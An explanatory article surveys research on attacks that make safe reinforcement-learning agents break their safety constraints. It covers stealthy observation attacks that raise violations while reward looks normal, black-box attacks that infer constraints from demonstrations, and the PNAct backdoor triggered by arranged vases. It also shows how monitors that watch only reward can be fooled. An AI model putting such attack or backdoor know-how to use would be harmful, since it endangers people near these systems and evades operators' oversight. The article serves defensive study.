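# Adversaries who attack an agent's safety constraints rather than its goals

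## What does it mean to attack a constraint rather than a goal?

Many automated agents pursue a goal within limits. An attacker can try to make such an agent break one of its limits, which is a constraint attack, or do its job badly, which is a goal attack. Research on the difference draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical score, and on the branch of game theory that studies how to protect many targets with few guards while an attacker watches.

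Suppose a self-driving delivery car has the goal of arriving quickly and the constraint of avoiding collisions. An attacker, perhaps a competitor, wants to make it late. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes how the attacker can do this by placing objects near the car that make its planning software overly cautious, so that the car fails its trip or completes it badly. The paper's testing tool, PlanFuzz, found nine previously unknown weaknesses of this kind in three planners from open-source driving systems.

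Another attacker wants the car to crash, and would be satisfied if it hit a cyclist and still delivered on time. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* and argue that the two harms are not comparable, since a collision may be catastrophic and a slower trip is not. The two attackers also push the same software in opposite directions, so a fix for one attack can make the other easier. Developers make planners conservative to avoid accidents, and the first attack exploits that conservatism.

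Most work on robustness has dealt with attackers who target an agent's goals. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) distinguish "performance attacks" from "safety attacks" and observe that existing methods for robust reinforcement learning considered only performance attacks. Researchers still commonly study pure goal attacks. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the attacker aims only to minimise the agent's reward.

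### The constrained decision process

The usual formal model divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, and they then move to a new state, partly by chance. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step also produces a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which is never negative and measures how badly the agent is breaking its constraint at that moment. For the car, the reward might be the distance covered, and the cost might be 1 for each second spent closer than two metres to another vehicle.

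Adding up the rewards over a whole trip, and averaging over everything that chance might do, gives the policy's expected total reward, $V_r(\pi)$. The same sum for costs gives $V_c(\pi)$. (Most papers multiply later steps by a discount factor slightly below one, so that the sums stay finite when there is no fixed end.) The designer sets a cost limit $\kappa$, and the agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \kappa .$$

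The agent must maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below $\kappa$. This problem is a constrained decision process, which the literature calls a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

The separate limit matters because reward and safety often conflict. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which raises its chance of a collision. An agent with no cost limit would accept that risk for the reward. The limit rules this out, but the unsafe policy still earns more than any safe one, and an attacker can exploit that.

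A constraint attack tries to push the agent's expected cost $V_c$ above the limit $\kappa$. Definitions in the literature are a little looser. Liu and colleagues call an attack "effective" if it raises the agent's expected cost at all, so an attack that increases a car's tailgating from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds per trip would count as effective even if the limit is 2 seconds.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, point out that total cost is the rate of violations per step multiplied by the number of steps. An attack that ends the trip early, for instance by wrecking the car, can lower the total while doing more damage. They therefore report the violation rate and how often trips end early alongside the total.

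### Limits on the total and limits at every step

A limit on expected total cost applies to the average over trips, so a single trip can go far over it. Suppose $\kappa$ is 2 seconds of tailgating per trip. One policy tailgates for 2 seconds on every trip. Another drives perfectly on 99 trips out of 100 and tailgates for 200 seconds on the remaining one. Both policies average 2 seconds per trip, so both meet the limit exactly.

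This is plainly the wrong notion for some constraints. Zhao and colleagues mention a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. Good behaviour on other occasions does not make up for one dropped glass. They put collision avoidance in the same class, and require the cost of each transition to stay at or below a threshold $w$ on every trajectory the policy can produce.

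Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the possibilities between these extremes. A designer can limit the total or each step, and can require the limit to hold on average or with certainty. A limit on the total that must hold with certainty is equivalent to limiting each step to whatever budget remains. If a trip has a budget of 2 and the car has already used 1.5, the next step may use at most 0.5. Wachi and colleagues also convert limits on the average total into per-step limits, but the threshold then depends on the policy, which makes this less convenient in practice. It is harder to convert between limits that hold on average and limits that hold with certainty. Requiring certainty is usually safer but, as they note, usually lowers reward.

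The choice also changes what an attacker has to do. If the limit is on the average, the attacker must shift the agent's behaviour often enough, or severely enough, to move the mean, whereas a single violation is enough to break a per-step limit. The attacker may not even need to cause that violation directly. Li and colleagues show that a state can satisfy the constraint when it is already too late to avoid a violation, as when a car is three metres from a wall at high speed. They define the robust invariant set as the states from which some policy can stay safe whatever the adversary does. Outside it, some sequence of disturbances will force a violation however well the agent drives, so the attacker's main task is to get the car out of that set.

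Expected total cost remains one of the most popular formulations, partly because it has the same mathematical structure as reward, so the same algorithms can handle both. Results about expected total cost do not automatically apply to a requirement such as "never collide".

### What a threat model must specify

A claim that an agent is robust means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker the claim covers. The threat model has to specify what the attacker wants, what it can change and by how much, what it knows, and who moves first.

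The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers several of these. It classifies attacks by goal, capability, knowledge and the stage of learning at which they occur. The goals include availability breakdown, where users cannot get timely service, and integrity violation, where the system misperforms in a way that suits the attacker. Making the car late resembles an availability breakdown, and making it crash resembles an integrity violation. The match is only approximate, because "integrity" covers any misbehaviour the attacker chooses and does not separate a broken safety limit from a botched task. For cars, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) comes closer to the distinction, with collisions in one category of outcome and sudden braking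 or changes of speed in another.

We can state the attacker's aim more exactly by giving the attacker a reward function too. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes this function as $g(s,a,r)$, which depends on the state, the agent's action and the reward the agent receives. Setting $g=-r$ gives the goal attacker. Setting $g=1$ when the agent takes the action the attacker prefers, and 0 otherwise, gives an attacker who wants to steer the agent towards a chosen behaviour. A constraint attacker fits the same template with $g=c$, where $c$ is the agent's cost.

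McMahan and colleagues also list four places where an attacker can interfere within a single step, in the order in which they come up:

1. The attacker changes the state itself, for example by pushing an obstacle into the road.
2. The attacker changes the observation. The obstacle is eight metres away and the sensor reports twelve.
3. The attacker changes the action, so that the software commands the brakes and the wheels receive something weaker.
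4. The attacker changes the reward that the agent receives.

Tampering with the reward is harmless against an agent that has finished learning and acts only on what it observes, since reward no longer affects its choices. It matters during training, as does control of the training data, which lets an attacker plant a fault long before anyone deploys the agent. *PNAct* (2025) describes such an attack on safe reinforcement learning. It plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that raises the agent's cost, the measure of its constraint violations. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most attacks work through the state, which it takes to include observations, the environment and training data, and relatively few work through rewards or actions.

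Papers also limit the size of the interference, because an attacker who could replace the whole camera feed would win against almost any controller. For observation attacks, the altered observation must usually stay within some distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. Fan and colleagues, for instance, let the attacker shift every coordinate of the observation by up to $\epsilon$. They apply the bound in the sensor's raw units, so the same value of $\epsilon$ can be trivial for one robot and severe for another. McMahan and colleagues allow a more general set of feasible manipulations, which may depend on what has already happened in the step. They limit the attacker because some changes are physically impossible and others would expose the attacker.

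An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box (full knowledge of the system) to black-box (little or none beyond perhaps the ability to submit inputs and see outputs). Published constraint attacks cover much of this range. Liu and colleagues' attacks use the agent's own policy network and its critics, which are learned estimates of future reward and cost. Fan and colleagues assume an attacker with far less, who has 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying per target and a similar environment to practise in, and who never queries the target's policy while preparing the attack. Keeping the policy secret would not rule out this attacker.

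### Who moves first

In most of these set-ups, the agent's policy is fixed before the attack begins, just as a developer trains and releases a policy before the world or an adversary acts. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that this order is a basic feature of deployment, and that much earlier work ignored it by treating the two sides as moving at once.

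The standard game-theory model for this is the Stackelberg game, in which the defender (the leader) commits to a strategy and the attacker (the follower) sees it before choosing. The attacker's best response is the choice that gains the most against the defender's strategy. McMahan and colleagues show that finding it against a fixed policy is an ordinary planning problem in which the attacker's "actions" are the permitted alterations. Standard methods solve this problem in time polynomial in its size. Finding the best policy for the defender to commit to is much harder. It is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations, even if the defender will accept an approximate answer.

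The leader can commit to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, by fixing the probabilities and leaving each draw to chance. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes ARMOR, a system that applied this idea to police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. In the model, an attacker who watches for long enough learns how often each terminal has a patrol, but not where the patrol will be tomorrow. If the follower could see the result of the draw before acting, the leader would gain nothing by randomising, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. How much a defender can gain by committing first depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict.

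### Why the game is general-sum

A game is zero-sum if the two sides' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, and general-sum otherwise. Goal attacks are naturally zero-sum because the agent tries to maximize its reward $r$ and the attacker tries to minimize it, so the attacker's payoff is $g=-r$.

Constraint attacks are different. Suppose that the attacker's payoff is the agent's expected cost, $U_A = V_c$. The defender values the task and dislikes violations, which a common simplification writes as $U_D = V_r - \lambda V_c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on safety. If the defender did not care about the task, $U_D$ would be just $-\lambda V_c$, and measuring the attacker's payoff in units $\lambda$ times smaller would make the game zero-sum. With the task included, the same change of units gives

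$$U_D + \lambda U_A = V_r .$$

The payoffs now add up to the reward, which varies from one outcome to the next. No other choice of units helps either, unless reward happens to move in lockstep with cost. Some invented numbers for the delivery car, with $\lambda = 2$, show what this means:

| Outcome | Reward | Cost | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, keeps its distance | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
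| Slow, keeps its distance | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Fast, tailgates for 3 seconds | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The attacker is indifferent between the fast safe trip and the slow safe trip, but the defender is not, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Moving from the slow trip to the tailgating one even benefits both sides, though this depends on the weighted sum, since a defender with a strict limit of 2 seconds would refuse the tailgating trip at any reward. However strictly the defender treats the limit, the attacker remains indifferent between the two safe trips, and that is enough to make the game general-sum.

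Real attackers have other reasons not to want the exact opposite of what the defender wants. Korzhyk and colleagues cite work on terrorism in which the attacker's payoff also depends on how expensive the attack is and on the target's propaganda value, and the defender may care little about either.

Conitzer notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed strategy to commit to is also the one with the best guaranteed outcome against any opponent. The defender can find it by assuming the worst, and already knows the attacker's payoffs, which are the defender's own with the sign reversed. In a general-sum game, the cautious strategy and the best commitment can differ, and the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs to compute the best commitment.

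## Why can an attack break the constraint while the agent seems to do better?

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The safe route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and a shortcut across a busy yard has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. The cost limit $\kappa$ is 0.1. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its expected reward is $1+p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The best it can do within the limit is to take the shortcut 10% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.1 and an expected cost of 0.1.

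The best policies in constrained decision processes generally randomise, so a controller that tosses a weighted coin at a fork is less contrived than it may look. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which covers learning algorithms for these processes, such policies randomise in up to as many states as there are constraints. This is consistent with the robot's case, which has one constraint and one fork.

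An attacker who can distort what the robot sees might change how often it takes the shortcut:

| | Chance of shortcut | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Constraint attack | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal attack | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The constraint attack raises the cost to five times the limit. Someone who watched only the reward would see it rise by more than a third and might think the robot had improved. The goal attack lowers the reward slightly and makes the robot perfectly safe. A developer who tested the robot only against goal attacks would see its cost fall each time and could wrongly conclude that the constraint was secure.

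Not every constraint attack raises the reward. Suppose the robot can also drive into a ditch, which gives a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. An attacker who sends it into the ditch half the time, and down the safe route otherwise, produces the same average cost of 0.5 but lowers the average reward to 0.5. Whether the harm shows up in the reward depends on which unsafe behaviour the attacker causes.

### Tempting policies

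Liu and colleagues work this out in general. Write $\nu(s)$ for the false observation that their attacker puts in place of the true one, $s$, and $\pi\circ\nu$ for the agent's policy when it acts on the false observations. They judge an attack by its effectiveness $J_E$ and its stealthiness $J_S$:

$$J_E = V_c(\pi\circ\nu) - V_c(\pi), \qquad J_S = V_r(\pi\circ\nu) - V_r(\pi).$$

An attack is effective if $J_E$ is above zero, and stealthy if $J_S$ is zero or more. Pushing the robot onto the shortcut half the time scores 0.4 on both. The ditch attack also has a $J_E$ of 0.4, but its $J_S$ is −0.6, so it is not stealthy.

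This notion of stealth assumes that operators monitor task performance. Liu and colleagues argue that performance is easy to track through measures such as speed or distance to the goal, whereas a safety measure may show no problem until there is a collision. They considered a stricter definition that would also count an unusual rise in reward as suspicious, but decided against it because operators usually set a minimum for performance, and it is hard to say what would be too good. For example, a car that arrives early usually doesn't set off an alarm.

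A tempting policy is one that earns more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no safe policy can earn more than the best safe one. For the delivery robot, taking the shortcut 11% of the time is already tempting. Some problems have no tempting policies. If $\kappa$ were 1, the robot could take the shortcut every time and stay within the limit, and no policy would earn more, so the developer could ignore the constraint and train for reward alone.

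An attacker can therefore break the limit by helping the agent earn more reward. Liu and colleagues' maximum-reward attacker chooses the false observations that maximize the agent's expected reward. If the agent starts with the best safe policy and the attack raises its reward at all, the result is a tempting policy, so the attack is both stealthy and effective. The attacker does not need to know the constraint, because the developer has already found the most reward the agent can earn safely, and any policy that earns more must be unsafe.

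Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attacker makes the expected cost as high as possible. It is indifferent between the shortcut and the ditch, since both cost 1, whereas the maximum-reward attacker would always choose the shortcut. Neither attacker reduces the reward the most, so the worst attack for reward is different from the worst attack for cost. Liu and colleagues also prove that neither attacker gains anything by randomising, because the agent's policy is already fixed when the attacker chooses.

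The guarantee for the maximum-reward attacker depends on the agent starting from the best safe policy. Suppose the robot is overcautious and takes the shortcut only 2% of the time. An attack that raises this to 8% increases both reward and cost, so it is effective and stealthy by the definitions above. But the cost of 0.08 is still within the limit.

### Why the best policy has no margin

An agent with the best safe policy has no such slack. Liu and colleagues show that if a problem has tempting policies, the best safe policy has an expected cost of exactly $\kappa$.

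Suppose instead that the best policy $\pi^*$ cost less than $\kappa$, and take any tempting policy $\pi'$, which must cost more than $\kappa$. Before each trip the agent could toss a weighted coin, follow $\pi'$ for the whole trip with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - V_c(\pi^*)}{V_c(\pi') - V_c(\pi^*)},$$

and follow $\pi^*$ otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is exactly $\kappa$, so it meets the limit. It also earns more than $\pi^*$, because $\pi'$ does. So $\pi^*$ was not the best policy after all. If we start from a robot that always takes the safe route, and use "always take the shortcut" as the tempting policy, then $\alpha = (0.1-0)/(1-0) = 0.1$, which is the 10% mixture we began with.

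The proof needs a slightly larger class of policies than usual, because the agent has to remember the result of the toss for the whole trip. If the designer allowed only policies that take the same route every time, the best one would take the safe route and have a cost of 0 rather than 0.1. Liu and colleagues note that in most environments ordinary policies, which can randomise at each step, are enough. The result also holds only on average, since each of the robot's trips has a cost of either 0 or 1.

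Any attack that raises an optimal agent's expected cost, even slightly, therefore breaks the limit. This happens because the agent is asked to earn as much reward as the limit allows, and better training would not prevent it.

### How much damage is possible in theory?

Liu and colleagues also give an upper bound on the expected cost under attack, for any policy that is safe when nobody attacks it. They first find a ceiling, $D$, on the expected cost that the attacker can add by distorting a single observation, and then extend it to a whole episode:

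$$D = 2C_m\,L\epsilon\,(p_{\max} + \gamma H), \qquad V_c(\pi\circ\nu) \le \kappa + D H\,(1 + 4\gamma H L\epsilon).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted total of a cost of 1 at every step. $C_m$ is the largest cost the agent can incur in one step, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability, over all states and actions, that the next state is unsafe. The attacker can move each observation by at most $\epsilon$, and $L$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its observations. The attacker can therefore change the probability of any set of actions by at most $L\epsilon$ in a single step.

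Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$ and $L\epsilon = 0.01$, so the attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities by at most one percentage point. Then $H$ is 100 and $D$ is at most 2, so the bound is about $2 \times 100 \times 4.96$, or roughly 990. This bound is uninformative, because even an agent that incurred the maximum cost at every step would have a discounted total of only $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. The bound drops below 100 only when $L\epsilon$ is under about 0.0025, and guaranteeing at most one extra unit of cost would require $L\epsilon$ to be about 0.00005.

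Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it shrinks to $\kappa$ as $\epsilon$ or $L$ goes to zero, but we learn little from this about attacks of a realistic size.

A simpler argument gives a lower upper bound with the same numbers. If the attacker changes the agent's action with probability at most 1% at each step, an attacked trip is identical to an unattacked one until the first changed action. The chance of a change within 100 steps is at most $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If we assume the maximum cost at every step from the first change onwards, the attack adds at most about 50 to the total cost. This is still an upper bound, not a forecast, but it shows why long trips are a problem, since a tiny influence at each step has many chances to matter.

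Liu and colleagues infer from the term for the probability of entering an unsafe state that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That may be good advice, but the bound gives it little support, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the term adds at most 1 to the 99 already in the bracket.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar bound for teams of agents. To a first approximation, the extra cost it allows grows linearly with $\epsilon$ but with the square of the number of agents whose observations the attacker controls. They infer that compromising more agents could be more effective than distorting each one's observations more. With one agent and the numbers above, however, their bound is about 600, which is also far over 100, so their experiments are a safer guide.

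### Attacks on trained agents

Liu and colleagues trained a simulated car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" with PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that adjusts the penalty on cost during training until the agent meets its cost limit. The limit here was 5. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and incurs cost if it crosses one or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for travelling round a circle, and incurs cost whenever it leaves a strip narrower than the circle.

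The comparison attack is an existing attack on reward, adapted to strike only when the agent's predicted future cost is high. It makes the agent's actions as different as possible from its normal ones. The table gives average reward and cost for agents with no special defences.

| Task | No attack (reward / cost) | Adapted goal attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
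| Car-Run | 561 / 0.16 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

Car-Run is the clearest case. The cost rose from 0.16 to about 184 in a 200-step episode, while the reward rose from 561 to 625. The adapted goal attack raised the cost to only 3.7, which counts as effective but is under the limit of 5. Random noise of the same size raised it to about 17.

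Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that minimises reward. In Car-Run it cut the reward to 497 and the cost to zero, just as the goal attack does to the delivery robot. Cost also fell in Ant-Run and Ant-Circle, and it stayed at zero in Drone-Run. But goal attacks can also raise the cost. The original version of the reward attack, before they adapted it, drove it up to 48 in Drone-Run and to 42 in Drone-Circle, where the cost was higher than under either constraint attack.

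The trained car's cost was 0.16, well below the cost limit of 5, so the proof about optimal policies does not explain why it was so easy to attack. The reason is probably that the car was driving just under the speed limit. In this task, speed adds no cost until the agent crosses the speed limit, and then adds 1 at every step. A car slightly below the speed limit therefore has a cost near zero, but a small push is enough to make it speed continually.

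Results from Fan and colleagues fit this explanation. They attacked cars that had learned to drive more slowly under another training method, FOCOPS. Without an attack, these cars earned a reward of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the PPO-Lagrangian car. They incurred no cost under attacks of up to $\epsilon = 0.10$, even when the attacker could calculate exactly how the controller would respond to small changes in its input. At $\epsilon = 0.20$, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the PPO-Lagrangian car. FOCOPS does not guarantee such a margin, though, since Liu and colleagues raised the cost of their own FOCOPS car from 0 to 27 with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

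The damage varied a lot between training methods. In Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the cost to 23 for CVPO and to between 42 and 168 for SAC-Lagrangian, depending on its settings. All of these costs are well over 5, but the figure of 184 comes from the most vulnerable agent.

### When the attack is not stealthy

The maximum-reward attack pushed cost far above the limit in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, but anyone watching the reward would have noticed it. The car's reward fell from 447 to 296 and the drone's from 707 to 122.

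In theory, an ideal maximum-reward attacker would never leave the agent with less reward than before, because it can always leave the observations alone. The attacker in the experiments relied on learned estimates of future reward, and errors in these estimates evidently led it to choose attacks that lowered the reward. Liu and colleagues say that how well their attacks perform depends heavily on the quality of these estimates. The Circle tasks may also contain something like the ditch, because a robot that has left the strip without getting near the circle incurs cost and earns little reward.

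The maximum-cost attacker also fell short of the ideal. An ideal one would cause at least as much cost as any other attack of the same size, but the maximum-reward attack caused more in Ant-Run (121 against 66) and in Car-Circle (89 against 39). The costs in the table therefore understate the worst case.

Even in Car-Run, the attack stays hidden only if the monitor checks just for falling reward. Without an attack, the car's reward varied by only about 1 around its average of 561, so a monitor that also flagged unusually high reward would easily have caught the jump to 625. In Ant-Run, the reward rose by only 11, from 703 to 714, which would have been harder to detect.

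Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in teams. In one of their tasks, six agents control simulated robotic hands, and the attacker distorts what some of them observe. The other agents can partly compensate, for instance by moving out of the way, so Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that anticipates this. With three of the six agents compromised, it raised the cost for one training method from 0 to 21.4, while the reward went from 619 to 627. Random noise of the same size caused no cost. For another method, the cost rose from 66 to 130, and the reward again rose slightly. These changes in reward are much smaller than the normal variation between episodes, so they are better described as no change than as an improvement.

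Zhu and colleagues recommend monitoring safety as well as reward. A monitor could compare the cost the agent should incur with the cost it does incur, and raise an alarm if cost climbs while reward looks normal. This would expose every successful attack in the table above if the monitor can measure the true cost. A monitor that relies on the same corrupted sensors as the agent may also miss the violation, so a speed monitor, for example, would need its own speedometer.

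### What the attacker needs to know

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has access to the agent's internals, and in Zhu and colleagues' study the attacker also sees the state of the whole team. Constraint attacks do not need this much access.

Fan and colleagues' attacker does not know the constraint and has to infer it from 20 recordings of safe behaviour. The attacker trains its own agent on the same task and compares the situations that agent reaches with those in the recordings. The constraint probably forbids situations that the reward-seeking agent reaches and the safe demonstrator avoids. This is the idea of a tempting policy in reverse, since the attacker infers the constraint from the rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator avoids.

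Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four of the Run and Circle tasks and on the driving simulator MetaDrive, with three perturbation sizes for each. In 12 of these 15 conditions, it caused more cost than random noise. In 7 of the 12, it also beat both of Liu and colleagues' attacks, although those had access to the target's internals. At the largest perturbations, the cost over an episode of up to 300 steps rose from 0.1 to 257 for the car in the Run task, and from 0 to 256 for the drone.

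They conclude that reward can hide a loss of safety. The MetaDrive results support this well. The cost, which counts steps spent speeding, rose from 0.01 to about 12, while the reward stayed within 4% of its normal value. The drone in the Run task is a weaker example. Its reward rose from 829 to 964 as the attack grew stronger, but it was 1,137 without an attack, so the attack was never stealthy in Liu and colleagues' sense.

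Two further tests show what the attacker learns from the recordings. In the first, where the attacker had access to the target's policy network, Fan and colleagues scrambled the labels that distinguished safe recordings from the learner's behaviour and left the rest of the attack unchanged. For the car in the Circle task, the cost fell from 101 to 53, not far above the 39 that random noise caused. So the attacker had learned something about the constraint.

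In the second test, the attacker used recordings of a different controller doing the same task. The attack worked about equally well, with a median cost 1.03 times that of the original attack. A company would therefore gain little by keeping its robot's logs secret if anyone else had published logs of a safe robot doing the same job.

The attack did worse than random noise at the smallest perturbation for the car in the Run task and at two of the three perturbation sizes for the drone. The car rarely violates the constraint, and the attacker sometimes failed to recover the constraint from recordings of the target, although recordings of another controller then worked.

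Someone who publishes recordings could also spoil them on purpose. Fan and colleagues tried adding noise and mixing in random behaviour, with erratic results. For the drone in the Run task, the cost of the attack ranged from 0.16 to 25 times its original level. For the drone in the Circle task, spoiling the recordings usually weakened the attack, but it also made them much less useful for training a robot by imitation.

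Training controllers to resist attacks also had mixed results. Controllers that Liu and colleagues trained under simulated attack still reached costs of 65 to 67 in the car's Circle task, compared with 97 for the undefended controller. In the drone's Run task they did worse than the undefended controller, reaching costs of 108 and 210 compared with its 66. Penalising a controller during training for reacting to small changes in its observations lowered the cost more consistently, but could also lower the normal reward, in one case from 1,137 to 553.

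Fan and colleagues also attacked a small camera-guided robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, and never did so under random noise or with no attack. Average cost rose from 9% of the maximum to 65%. Most of that 65% probably comes from runs that ended early, because the cost includes every step the robot could not drive after leaving the track, and the typical run ended less than a third of the way through. Leaving the track also carries a heavy reward penalty. The experiment shows that the attack works on a physical machine, but an attack like this is easy to notice.

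This attacker knows little about the controller, but at every step it can read the current observation and alter any part of it before the controller acts. For the physical robot, Fan and colleagues assumed that the software processing the camera images was already compromised, rather than trying to fool the camera itself.

The attacker in *PNAct* needs no access to the sensors, but must plant a backdoor in the policy before the user receives it. The user pays the attacker to train a policy, or downloads one the attacker has made. The policy normally imitates the best safe policy. When the trigger appears, it imitates an agent that maximises reward and ignores cost, so the backdoor is in effect a tempting policy that the attacker can switch on. In the experiments, the trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases in a room, which an attacker could create by moving the vases.

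*PNAct* also uses stricter definitions than Liu and colleagues. An effective backdoor must both raise the cost and push it above the limit. A stealthy one must not lower the reward when the trigger appears, and must keep the cost within the limit when the trigger is absent. Under the last condition, a user could test the policy at length and find nothing wrong unless the tests happened to include the trigger.

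The backdoored policies met both definitions in 40 of 45 configurations, which covered three simulated robots, three methods of safe training and five training schedules. In one configuration, the trigger raised a car's reward from 16.9 to 26.6 and its cost from 16.7 to 46.8, past the limit of 25. The vases alone don't explain the increase in cost, because they made almost no difference to the cost of a car trained by the same method without a backdoor.

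Some of the 40 successes were very narrow. In one, the cost was 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it, a small difference given how much the cost varied between episodes. Of the five failures, three missed only the effectiveness standard, one missed only the stealth standard, and one missed both.

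## Can one simulated adversary stand for both kinds of attack?

Training an agent against one simulated adversary that maximises the sum of harm to the task and harm to safety generally does not prepare it for both goal attacks and constraint attacks, because the disturbance that hurts the task most is often not the one that hurts safety most. In Liu and colleagues' Car-Run task, for example, the attack that minimised the car's reward also reduced its safety violations to zero.

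### Two separate worst cases

Let $\mu$ be the adversary's policy, the rule by which it chooses disturbances such as a push or an obstacle. It is convenient here to measure safety with a score $u$ that is high when the agent is safe, and to set a floor $b$ in place of a cost limit. (If the safety score at each step is 1 minus the cost, the two are equivalent.) Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, write the agent's problem as

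$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu} V_r(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\mu} V_u(\pi,\mu)\ge b .$$

The agent maximises the reward it can guarantee, while keeping the safety it can guarantee at or above $b$. Each guarantee is a minimum over $\mu$, and the $\mu$ that minimises reward can differ from the one that minimises safety.

Suppose a delivery robot follows a fixed policy and the adversary has two options. In option x, the adversary parks a van across the route, so the robot waits safely and never arrives. In option y, the adversary hides a warning sign, so the robot drives through a crowd and arrives on time.

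| | Reward | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (van) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y (hidden sign) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate worst cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The separate worst cases add up to 0, but an adversary that minimises the sum can get it no lower than 1, even by randomising between x and y. Giving safety a different positive weight $\lambda$ does not help, because x then scores $\lambda$ and y scores 1, so the minimum is still above 0. In general, the minimum of a sum is never below the sum of the minimums, so a merged adversary can understate the combined damage but never overstate it.

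### What this does to Lagrange multipliers

Most methods for constrained problems, including PPO-Lagrangian, weight safety by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Training raises $\lambda$ when the agent breaks the constraint and lowers it when the agent satisfies the constraint by a margin. The agent maximises $V_r+\lambda(V_u-b)$.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, explain why this works when there is no adversary. The reward and safety totals come from the same environment, so the agent can add $r+\lambda u$ at each step and treat the result as an ordinary reward. Strong duality also holds, so with the right multiplier, the best score in the penalised problem equals the reward of the best safe policy. When reward and safety have different worst cases, the two totals come from different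 environments, and no single per-step reward represents their sum.

If a developer merges the adversaries anyway in the robot example, whether training detects the safety violation depends on the initial value of the multiplier $\lambda$. With a floor of 0.5, the merged adversary minimises reward plus $\lambda$ times (safety − 0.5), so x scores $0.5\lambda$ and y scores $1-0.5\lambda$. If $\lambda$ starts below 1, the adversary chooses x. Measured safety is then perfect, so training lowers $\lambda$, which puts x's score further below y's. This continues until $\lambda$ reaches zero and the constraint has no effect. If $\lambda$ starts above 1, the adversary chooses y, and training raises $\lambda$ without limit, as it should for a policy that y makes unsafe.

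A more careful developer could compute the two worst cases separately and then add them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that strong duality can still fail. We can read its example as a machine that is either working or under inspection. Each step of work earns a reward of 1, and each step of inspection adds 1 to the safety score. While the machine works, the agent can request an inspection, which lasts one step. Requests fail with a probability between 25% and 75%. A goal attacker wants requests to succeed, because inspections take time away from work, so the worst case for reward is a 25% failure rate. The worst case for safety is a 75% failure rate, which leads to the fewest inspections.

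With a discount factor of 0.5 and a safety floor of 0.1, the best safe policy requests an inspection 42% of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.727. The best that the multiplier method can promise, by Ma and colleagues' formula, is 1.755. (Their own illustration sets the floor at 1, which no policy can meet, since even an agent that always requests an inspection can guarantee only 0.22.)

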